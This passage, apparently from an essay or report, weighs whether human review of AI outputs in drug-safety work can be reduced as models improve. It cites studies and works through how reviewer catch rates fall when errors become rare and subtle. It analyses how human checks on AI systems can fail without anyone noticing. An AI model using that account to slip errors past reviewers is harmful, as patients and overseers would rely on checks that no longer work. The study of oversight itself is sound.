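There is some evidence that checks lose value as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every arrangement of agents, and that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. The link between a strong single agent and smaller gains from a team also held up best in their statistical checks. Because this evidence concerns additional models and not people, it better supports removing an automatic critic, as Bayer did with PRINCE's query reviewer, than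 removing a toxicologist.

The case for less human checking is stronger for narrow tasks with a clear right answer. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the field, considers tasks such as finding labelling errors more practical than leaving a model to reason about drug safety alone, partly because a reference standard can confirm the result. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues make a similar case for searching the literature for side effects, which drug companies must do and still do mostly by hand. They propose to reduce review teams' manual work, though all four researchers work for GSK, which would benefit from the savings. Screening is a sensible place to try this if someone also checks a sample of the articles the model rejects.

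The usual reply is that people overlook errors more often when errors are rare. This is plausible, but none of the experiments on AI-assisted review described above tested it. Pharmacists in the pill-checking experiment saw far more wrong advice than they normally do, so its results cannot settle the question.

There is better evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to see, as with the altered sentences in the Microsoft editing tests. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* similarly warns that unsafe recommendations from clinical models are difficult to detect without systematic review. It also cites an experiment where pharmacists working with an LLM detected serious harm 1.5 times as well as pharmacists working alone. Some of the time better models save could therefore go into better tools for reviewers.

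Even if reviewers become less alert, a better model can still leave fewer errors after review. Suppose a pipeline's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 30% because errors have become rare and subtle. The errors left after review fall from 2 to 1.4 per 100 answers. But the reviewer now removes only 0.6 errors per 100 answers, down from 8, for the same amount of reading. A company that still assumed an 80% catch rate would expect 0.4 remaining errors per 100 answers, less than a third of the true number. It would discover the difference only by planting errors or by having a second expert audit some of the answers the first approved.
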